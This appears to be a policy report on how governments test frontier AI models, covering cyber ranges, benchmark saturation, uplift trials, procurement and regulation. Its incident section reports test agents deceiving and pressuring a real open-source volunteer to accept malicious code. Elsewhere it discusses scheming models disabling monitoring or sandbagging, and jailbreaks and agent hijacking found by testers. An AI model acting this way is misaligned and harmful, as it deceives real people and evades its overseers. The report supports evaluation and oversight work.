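On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped to build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise", so the models had to find unintended weaknesses. The testers told them to take control of the research division's systems and gave them no other guidance.

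AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs. Succeeding in all 12 gives a confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate, so even this small sample rules out the possibility that the model usually fails on this range.

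GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours in the headlines was presumably the fastest run. An attacker who could afford to start a dozen runs at once might care more about the fastest time than the median.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run also used 73.1 million tokens. If the institute had capped each run at that number, the model would probably have scored about six out of 12, with no change in its ability.

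Zorz lists many caveats from the institute's technical report. Most suggest that the result overstates the danger to a well-run company, but some suggest that it understates it.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| The developer's cyber safeguards were off | Higher than a member of the public would get |
| Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to attacks | Higher |
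| One set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation | Higher |
| The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Higher than against a company that installs updates promptly |
| An error in the network's setup let the models skip an early part of the attack | Higher |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, old systems or real users | Unclear: simpler to explore, but with fewer places to find a weakness |
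| No person guided the models, and better software or bigger budgets might have helped | Lower |

The setup error is the most awkward of these because it made it easier for models to get in from outside, which was the ability the institute wanted to test. It doesn't explain the whole result, since the models still had to defeat protected systems inside the network, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute could correct the error and rerun the models to find out how much it mattered.

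*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reached a less alarming conclusion about one of the same models, reporting that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning, and a network with a setup error and some protections switched off is not fully hardened. The evaluators may also have given the model different amounts of time. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days to solve Zero Energy, so it could have failed a shorter test.

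### How fast the tests wear out

AI models first succeeded on a small, weakly defended network, and eight months later they succeeded repeatedly on a hardened one. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the UK institute had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". The institute's other ranges have not lasted long either. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to solve "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, and succeeded in three of ten attempts.

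A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. ExploitBench became saturated within months of the Kimi K3 report. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a technology company's blog, reports that the model scored 100% on the original benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Contamination may explain some of the 61-point gap, since the older flaws and their fixes had been public for longer, and the new flaws may also have been harder. Either way, an official who saw only the 100% would overestimate what the model could do with a newly discovered flaw.

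Two academic reviews suggest that benchmarks often become saturated. Ott and colleagues examined 3,765 vision and language benchmarks in 2022 and found that a large fraction quickly approached saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied 60 language model benchmarks that major developers had used in their technical reports, and found that nearly half were saturated. Benchmarks with hidden test questions resisted saturation no better than public ones, because hiding the questions keeps models from memorising the answers but doesn't stop them from getting better at the subject. Benchmarks written by experts lasted longer than crowdsourced ones.

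Harder tests stay hard for less time than their designers might hope. AISI reported in May that the length of the tasks models could complete in its narrow set of cyber tests had been doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. If the doubling time were four months, a cyber range with tasks twice as long as today's best models can complete would stay too hard for about four months, and one with tasks eight times as long would stay too hard for a year. Each extra year would need another eightfold increase, and experts have to build and check every range.

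A saturated range can still provide some information. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but the newer one took just over a third of the time and cost less than half as much. Testers can keep recording time and cost after the success rate reaches 100%, or add defenders and repeat the test. Partial scores help when models are still failing, because a range that records only success or failure can show 0% for one model and 100% for its successor, with no earlier sign of progress.

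### Does the test measure what people think it does?

ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks. Hacking also involves finding flaws, moving through a network and avoiding detection, so the score may mislead readers who take it as a measure of hacking in general. Models can be much better at some of these skills than at others. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual network attack tasks, 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 52% on evasion. Its predecessor scored 94%, 85% and 51%. A single score for cyber ability would have hidden how little the new model had improved at evasion, which could matter a great deal against a company with good defenders.

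Many language model benchmarks have weak construct validity, meaning they may not measure the ability they are meant to measure. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. The review found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined the ability, chose tasks to represent it and scored the answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. The sample covers academic papers, so government tests could be better or worse, but government testers often use or borrow from these benchmarks.

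The reviewers' main remedy is to define the ability before choosing the tasks. For a cyber test, the definition might be "the ability to take control of a medium-sized company's network, starting from outside, without its security staff noticing". That would show that the cyber range "The Last Ones" starts too far inside the network and doesn't test whether the attacker can avoid being noticed. A narrower definition would fit the range better, but it would be less useful to a minister who wants to know whether hospitals are safe.

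Testers could also check directly whether range scores predict performance on real networks. After recording each model's scores, they could have the models attack real companies' networks, with permission and under close supervision, and see whether the same models did best. The live network that Booz Allen used is a step in this direction. The companies would be taking a risk, though, and would probably insist on conditions that made the exercise less realistic.

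### Measuring people instead of models

Many of the attacks governments worry about involve a person using a model for help. An uplift study directly measures how much the model helps, usually with a randomised controlled trial. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and assign them at random to work with or without the model. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and a grader who doesn't know who had the model scores the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill and motivation, so a difference in scores too large to be luck probably comes from the model.

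The uplift a study measures depends on what the control group can use. If the control group has no tools, the measured uplift will include the benefit of facts that anyone could find with a search engine. If it has the internet, the study measures what the model adds to ordinary searching. A government deciding whether to worry about a new release might prefer to give the control group the best model already available. Three accurate studies of the same new model could find an uplift of 20 percentage points with the first control group, 10 with the second and 2 with the third.

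Asking people how much a model helped is a poor substitute for a control group. In a 2025 trial, the evaluator METR had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since early 2025, but people's ability to judge their own speed has probably not improved as much.

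Uplift studies need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. An improvement from 20% to 35% would take about 135 people in each group. An improvement from 5% to 10% would take about 430, although a doubling of the number of people who can carry out a dangerous procedure might worry a government more.

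In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a virology procedure. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, which probably means four people against five. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher, so the models could have almost doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it.

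Written tests had suggested a bigger effect. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published that April, OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A model that outscores experts on a written test may still be little help to a novice who doesn't know what to ask, misreads the answer or lacks manual skill. Models are often out of date by the time a large trial ends, and this trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable and may be better at guiding people through practical work.

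Researchers have started to agree on how to run these studies. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, organise their advice around four established kinds of validity and add a principle on transparency and repeatability:

- Statistical validity depends on having enough people and the right analysis to tell an effect from luck.
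- Internal validity depends on whether the model caused the difference. It suffers if people in the control group secretly use a chatbot, or if more people drop out of one group than the other.
- Construct validity depends on whether the tasks stand for the danger. Researchers usually have to use harmless procedures in place of dangerous ones, which may be easier or harder.
- External validity depends on whether the participants and conditions resemble real ones. Paid students with eight hours and a supervisor may not behave like a determined group with a year.

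*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such studies and identifies difficulties at every stage, from design to interpretation. Its suggested solutions include shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems that track model versions. Tracking matters because a developer can update a model during a trial, so that early and late participants use different versions.

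The US centre is working on common practices too, and NIST is taking comments on its draft guide to uplift studies, SP 2400-801, until 22 February 2027. Cyber testers could also use uplift studies. Zorz noted that the UK institute did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, so the Zero Energy results leave out what may be a common way for criminals to use the models.

### When a test causes harm

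To make a cyber test realistic, evaluators give a capable model a hard target, good tools and few restrictions. In July 2026, these conditions led agents in a British test to act against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters.

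The agents took their 19 unauthorised actions in ten of these runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. The institute acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented real harm.

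The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI stressed that the agents had not escaped from their secure environment, because the testers had deliberately left internet access open. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models but had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

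Mistakes in the instructions also contributed. In some runs, they led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended limits. The institute had also not told agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. But poor instructions only partly explain the behaviour, since some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

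The incident is hard to interpret as evidence about ordinary use because the filters were off, there were few events, and the institute could not be certain when an agent understood that it was dealing with the real world. An agent that knew the volunteer was real would be much more worrying than one that mistook the volunteer for part of the simulation. The institute described its evidence about what agents understood as mixed. But it did see agents try to deceive real people to achieve a goal without being told to, which it had never observed before.

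The institute has changed how it tests. Staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and the institute is adding finer controls on what agents in its ranges can reach. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run. It is checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route, and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed. It planned an independent review by METR. In an October follow-up on the causes, AISI (2026) wrote that testing environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

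It has also moved some of this research into simulations. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Simulations protect bystanders, but a model may behave differently in them.

Tighter controls also make capability tests less realistic. An agent tested without internet access can't search for tools and advice, so it may score lower than it would in a criminal's hands. Testers can partly make up for this by storing copies of useful software and documentation inside the range. But they can't safely reproduce everything an attacker might find or all the people an attacker might deceive, so for some abilities they will have to accept a score that is probably too low.

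## Do test results change what is bought, released or restricted?

A score that is too low does harm only if an accurate score would have led someone to act differently. Governments can act on a score when they buy a model, when a company is about to release one, and when a regulator supervises the company. The US government has detailed written rules for testing the models it buys. It has intervened more forcefully in releases, but it has not published any rule that links a score to a decision.

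### How a federal agency buys a model

Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, set the main rules for civilian agencies in two memoranda. In April, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to test the systems that vendors offer "to the greatest extent practicable". Contracts must also let the agency keep testing after the purchase. For independent evaluations, the agency must use its own data, which should resemble the data the system handles in use and be inaccessible to the vendor, in effect making a small held-out test. The agency can let the vendor run the tests, but it has to supervise closely and, if practicable, obtain results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce.

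In December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) added rules meant to keep language models truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a model card, which often includes the developer's own benchmark scores, and can also ask for the results of the vendor's bias tests. Vendors choose what goes into these documents, so they may report results selectively. The December memorandum also tells agencies to write contracts that they can terminate if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Neither memorandum sets a minimum score.

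The General Services Administration (GSA) has since written its own contract clause, effective from 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the government can run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend use of the model "at any time". A June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor dealt with performance problems. The final wording gives the government more power but makes suspension less dependent on test results, since officials can suspend a model that passed every test and need not reinstate one that has improved.

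The clause also requires contractors to report, within seven days, any material change that makes a model significantly more biased, less safe or less truthful. This is useful because a developer can update a model after an agency has tested it.

| Step | Who decides | Does a test result bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Try models before buying | Agency staff | No |
| Write the invitation to vendors | The agency | Not yet, but the agency can set a minimum score here |
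| Choose a supplier | Contracting officials | Only if the invitation made the result a condition |
| Monitor the model in use | The agency | Only if the contract sets a standard |
| Suspend use | The government | No, officials can suspend without a test |
| Terminate for default | Contracting officials | Only if it shows a breach that the vendor refuses to correct |

For the first step, agencies can use USAi, GSA's shared platform for trying out AI tools. Bordoloi (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using it by June and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. The US centre agreed in March to support the platform, and GSA said the centre would help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work. The two bodies also promised checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) also mentioned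 tools for measuring performance after deployment. Neither announcement set a pass mark or gave the centre a veto over purchases.

In 2026, the US government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a note to contractors from the law firm Burr & Forman. The order followed the company's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses, which a better test result would not have settled.

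### Choosing between two close models

Buyers who want to build their own tests can use a draft framework from NIST called TEVV-Athlon, after "test, evaluation, verification, and validation". NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) invited comments until 6 October. A TEVV-Athlon is a set of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the buyer wants to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasted this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". The framework is voluntary. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists its four stages: articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate.

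A benefits agency might want a model to check whether claims include all the required documents. If model A scores 88% and model B 86% on a public benchmark of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so A's lead could easily be luck.

In the first stage, the agency states its goal of catching incomplete claims without rejecting complete ones. In the second, it collects 400 old claims that neither vendor has seen, removes the names, and has two experienced clerks agree on the right answer for each. In the third, it runs both models on its own network.

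Model A gets 284 claims right (71%) and model B gets 312 (78%). Only A is right on 30 claims, and only B on 58. B's lead is 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3 and a 95% interval from roughly 2.5 to 11.5. B is probably more accurate on the agency's own work, which the public scores did not indicate.

The fourth stage is to question that result. The agency looks at the errors and finds two kinds:

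| Error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts an incomplete claim, which costs a clerk some time | 100 | 58 |
| Rejects a complete claim, which could leave someone without money for weeks | 16 | 30 |
| All errors | 116 | 88 |

If a wrongful rejection is w times as bad as a wrongful acceptance, A's weighted error total is 100 + 16w and B's is 58 + 30w. The totals are equal when w is 3, so the agency should prefer B if w is lower and A if it is higher. An agency that chose the weight after seeing these numbers could justify buying either model, so it should state the weight when it invites bids. With a weight of 5, A's total is 180 and B's is 208. A gap of that size could be due to chance, so the agency should test more claims before signing a contract.

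Marks, a risk consultant, notes that NIST's draft warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as a target. So the agency should avoid telling the vendor its score on the same 400 claims after every update.

### Defence contracts

Vought's memoranda do not bind buyers of national security systems, though the December one encourages them to follow it. The Pentagon follows its own practice, usually developmental testing in controlled conditions and then operational testing in realistic ones. A Test and Evaluation Master Plan sets out the tests, objectives and thresholds beforehand.

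Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, propose using these plans to decide whether AI models are reliable enough for military and intelligence work. They write for Apollo Research, which studies scheming, in which a model hides that it is pursuing goals its users don't share. A scheming model might disable its monitoring or deliberately do badly on a test. Pistillo and Stix want each plan to state an acceptable failure rate for such behaviour. Officials would check the results against that rate after each phase, and only models that did well enough in controlled tests would go on to realistic ones. If a model misbehaved in the realistic tests, testers would return it to controlled conditions to examine it more closely.

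They also want the results to affect contracts. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI under "other transaction" authority, which leaves the terms largely open to negotiation. Such agreements contain success metrics, and a company can receive a production contract if an official decides it has met them. If the metrics included failure rates for scheming, a bad test result could prevent the company from getting that contract.

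This would tie purchases to scores much more closely than the civilian rules do, but it is a recommendation, and Pistillo and Stix give no example of a company losing a contract this way. They also concede that researchers cannot yet set a precise threshold for scheming, and suggest using the rates to identify what is clearly intolerable.

Even a precise threshold would leave some results in doubt. Suppose a plan allows a failure rate of 1%, and a model fails 14 of 1,000 tests. The observed rate is 1.4%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.3%. The plan should therefore include a rule for whether a model passes when the interval contains the limit. For a weapon, officials might require the top of the interval to be below the limit.

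CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises advice from an international group of experts. They recommend using test data from conditions as close as possible to actual deployment, and searching again for hazards before a military system moves to a new setting. A contract based on one successful trial would not meet that standard if the system were later used elsewhere.

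### Faults that companies repaired

The best-documented effect of government testing on releases is that developers fix the flaws it finds. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that in 2025 the US centre helped to find two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's engineers at first considered them useless because of other safeguards. Researchers then combined them with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent had access to and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws.

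Government testers also found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude models. It was so serious that the company restructured its whole system of safeguards instead of just fixing that vulnerability.

Both accounts come from the companies, which had reasons to make the partnerships look productive. But OpenAI admitted that its own engineers had dismissed the vulnerabilities, which makes it more believable that outside testing changed the outcome. Neither company had to act on the findings, and neither reported delaying a launch because of them.

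### Releases that the government restricted

Anthropic voluntarily limited Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June it released Fable 5, which Tom's Hardware described as a watered-down version of Mythos with built-in safeguards. The government did not consider these safeguards sufficient, and the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, Anthropic responded by taking its most advanced models offline for all customers. Two weeks later some of its own employees still could not use them, presumably because American export rules can apply to foreign citizens working in the United States.

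The directive had legal force, unlike the testing provisions of the executive order Trump had signed earlier that month. Anthropic still had to decide how to comply, and its shutdown for every customer may have gone further than the directive required.

The administration's next step was less formal. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials wanted a limited release of GPT-5.6. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that only a small group of trusted partners could use GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", the Miami Herald reported. Altman also wrote that this was not the company's "preferred long term model".

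OpenAI formally restricted its own model at the government's request, but officials were approving its customers, and OpenAI had just seen its competitor Anthropic lose access to the market. Fear of similar treatment is probably not the whole explanation, because a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

These cases are strong evidence that the US government can change a release, but much weaker evidence that test scores lead it to do so. The White House knew about the capabilities of OpenAI's new model, but officials did not publish a test result that had triggered either restriction. Nor had they said in advance what would happen at a given score, which is one of the warning signs of evaluation theatre. The executive order's framework, with its 30-day access window, was not ready until August. *White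 House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that month that the White House had disclosed neither the metrics nor the starting date. The dispute over military use also makes it hard to tell how much officials were responding to Anthropic's models and how much to the company itself.

### Models released regardless

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July despite the joint American and British warning about its safeguards, and DeepSeek kept releasing models after the US centre criticised their security in 2025.

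American companies also sell models that do very well on dangerous tasks. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, although the model successfully attacked the Zero Energy range when tested with its safeguards off. OpenAI may still have acted on the result, since a developer can reasonably respond to a high capability score by strengthening safeguards instead of withholding the model. An outsider would need to test the public version separately to know whether its safeguards are good enough.

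A warning can also affect customers even when it has no effect on the developer, as Senator Ted Budd said of the centre's DeepSeek reports. That is plausible, but measuring it would require comparing what businesses bought with what they would have bought without the reports.

### What a European regulator can do

The EU has the clearest legal route from a test to a restriction. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. The law presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply, and developers that don't sign it must show another way that they comply.

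Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is correct for the test as the evaluator ran it. The setup error in Zero Energy put its internal validity in doubt. An evaluation is reproducible if another team using the same materials and methods would get consistent results. Secret questions make results harder for outsiders to reproduce, but a regulator can ask to see the questions.

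NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks is similarly meant to support the "validity, transparency, and reproducibility" of evaluations, but American developers do not have to follow it.

Companies that sign the European code also promise to define how much risk they will accept and to release a model only if it stays within that limit. This ties evaluations to decisions more firmly than a policy under which a company "may consider" a pause. But each company proposes its own limit, so the promise's effect depends largely on whether the AI Office challenges lenient ones.

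The Office can begin by requesting documents. It can evaluate the model itself if the documents don't establish whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The European Commission, to which the Office belongs, can then tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials decide at each step whether to continue, so no test score triggers these measures automatically.

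An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It did not delay the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to use since 2 August. The Commission's original proposal would also have made the AI Office the main supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, so that one body could trace a fault from the model to the product.

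| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the tester demand access to an unreleased model? | No | No | Yes, if the model falls under the Act |
| Who sets the standard for a good evaluation? | NIST, in voluntary guidance | The institute, for its own tests | The Act and its code of practice |
| Who can restrict a model? | The Commerce Department, through export controls | No body has a general power to stop a release | The Commission |
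| Does the law connect the restriction to an evaluation? | No | No | Yes, though officials keep discretion |

American regulators may eventually make more use of test results. Tom's Hardware noted that the 2025 AI Action Plan instructs them to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

The European system is better designed to turn a finding into a decision, but it has a shorter record. By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge whether a poor evaluation usually leads to a restriction. The voluntary American and British partnerships have at least led companies to fix specific faults. A regulator that can fine developers might get wider access but less candour, since a developer that volunteers a weakness could be providing evidence against itself.

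### When a score becomes a certificate

Buyers may also give a government result more weight than it deserves. Marks warns that an organisation can become very good at showing it completed an assessment without showing it assessed the right risk. A hospital may feel reassured to hear that government experts tested a model, even if they tested only whether it could hack a network and found that it could.

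Public scores make it more likely that buyers will take a good result in one area as evidence that a model suits other uses. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes NIST's AI Technology Evaluation as grading models "in select areas", but a company whose model did well at reading images of quantum dots could advertise itself as "tested by NIST" to customers with different needs.

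Shared testing within government carries a related risk. GSA hopes its work with the US centre will help agencies avoid duplicating effort, which is a sensible way to save money. But if a shared evaluation has a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw, and 25 agencies rely on it alone, there is a 10% chance that all of them will miss the flaw. If each agency also ran a small test of its own that caught the flaw half the time, independently of the others, at least one would almost certainly find it and could warn the rest. The benefit would be smaller in practice because real tests tend to miss some of the same flaws, but local tests would also use the agency's own data, as the April memorandum requires.

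Testers can make their results harder to misuse by naming the exact model version, listing the uses they did not test, and giving a date after which buyers should no longer rely on the score.

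## Can countries agree on how to measure?

A clear account of what a test covered also helps foreign governments. Most countries cannot afford to build a cyber range like Zero Energy, so they have to decide whether to rely on another country's results. Relying on them is reasonable only if a second competent institute would have got roughly the same results. When members of the Network first ran the same tests on the same model, they got different scores.

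### Degrees of agreement

Countries can agree on measurement to different degrees. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| What countries share | What it means | The Network's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Testers use terms such as "elicitation" in the same sense | It has published a glossary |
| Protocol | They follow the same rules for prompts, attempts and scoring | It has voluntary guidance for automated tests |
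| Software | They run tests with the same programs, so hidden settings match | Joint exercises have used Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot |
| The same test | Several countries test one model and compare the scores | It has published three joint exercises |
| Acceptance | One country relies on another's result without repeating the test | It has announced no such arrangement |

Countries can take these steps out of order. The Network ran its first joint tests in 2024, well before it had a protocol, and members learned from the disagreements what a protocol would need to cover.

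### Weighing the same kilogram

Physical measurement shows what it takes for countries to accept one another's results. In 1999 the heads of national measurement institutes signed an arrangement to recognise one another's calibration certificates. As a result, a Japanese factory can use an instrument calibrated by a German laboratory without paying a Japanese laboratory to check it again.

Laboratories support this trust by measuring the same object and comparing their answers. Suppose two of them weigh one steel kilogram, and each reports a value x and a 95% margin of uncertainty U before seeing the other's result. The results agree if

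|x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²) ≤ 1

If one laboratory finds that a weight is 12 micrograms too heavy, give or take 15, and another finds that the same weight is 40 too heavy, give or take 20, their results differ by 28 micrograms and the combined margin is 25. The difference is 1.12 times the margin, so at least one laboratory has probably made an error or understated its uncertainty.

In AI testing, the model takes the place of the steel weight, and the test, software and staff take the place of the scales. Open-weight models suit this kind of comparison because every institute can download the same file. But agreement is harder to reach than in weighing. There is no agreed definition of "hacking ability" as there is of the kilogram. Contamination and saturation can make a test useless within months, while scales can stay accurate for years. A developer can update a commercial model between two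 laboratories' tests, and a model may react to signs that it is being tested. Governments also have a stake in which country's model scores best.

### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported results on two public tests that all three ran. One was GSM8K, the set of arithmetic problems that Scale AI's GSM1k imitated. The other, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. The institutes knew the tests were probably saturated, but they wanted to learn about the testing process rather than the model.

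| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (% correct) | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, Singapore's first score was more than six points below the American one, although both teams had put the same eight worked examples in the prompt. The three teams shared their code and logs and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's output in different ways, and they set different limits on how much the model could write. A model that reaches the limit before giving its answer fails the question, even if its reasoning was sound. Correcting the test setup raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points, or about 83 of the 1,319 questions.

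The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points. The published margins match one standard error for a test of this size, so the 95% margins would be about twice as wide. The kilogram formula gives a ratio of about 1, which is borderline. The formula is too lenient here because it assumes independent errors, but both institutes used the same questions. A small difference in their methods may well have remained.

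The gap on SQuAD 2.0 was much larger because the institutes deliberately prompted the model differently. The British team gave it basic instructions and no examples, while Singapore's team gave it basic instructions and four examples. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions. Answers were scored by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the words in the model's answer that are correct and recall R is the share of the correct words that the model gave. The American team's score was 9.4 points above the British team's, about nine times the combined 95% margin.

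The error bars on SQuAD 2.0 account for chance in which questions the test contained, but not for the laboratory's choice of prompt, which affected the results far more. A calibration laboratory would have to include comparable choices in its stated uncertainty. AI testers can do something similar by trying several reasonable prompts and reporting the spread of scores, as the institutes did to help reconcile their results. Testers can also define the ability more precisely, because a model's score with plain instructions and its best score after careful elicitation are different quantities.

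The American and British institutes also published joint evaluations of commercial models, covering an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. Both evaluations tested biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the first also tested safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, so the reports combined two sets of evidence about each model but gave little evidence of whether the institutes would get the same score on the same test. The two institutes worked together again on Kimi K3 in 2026.

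### Ten languages

The Network presented its second exercise in Paris in February 2025. One part examined whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore and Japan led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of about 700 English prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Members translated all or part of the set into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore then tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in all ten languages. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the institutes checked its judgements.

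The human reviewers accepted 85% of one model's answers on average and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japan's own runs, attacks that tried to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, both models did better in at least one other language than in English.

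The judge model was least reliable in Japanese, where it disagreed with people 18.9% of the time. Japan's institute published a detailed comparison for 400 prompts, in which people found 81 of one model's answers unacceptable and the judge flagged only 41 of those. Relying on the judge alone would have given a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. In the answers the judge missed, the tested model had often begun with a warning and then given harmful details anyway, and the judge had rated the answer acceptable because of the warning.

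In this comparison, the judge never rejected an answer that people accepted. That may be partly because the reviewers could see its verdicts and were influenced by them. Japan's team recommended hiding both the verdicts and the model's name in future.

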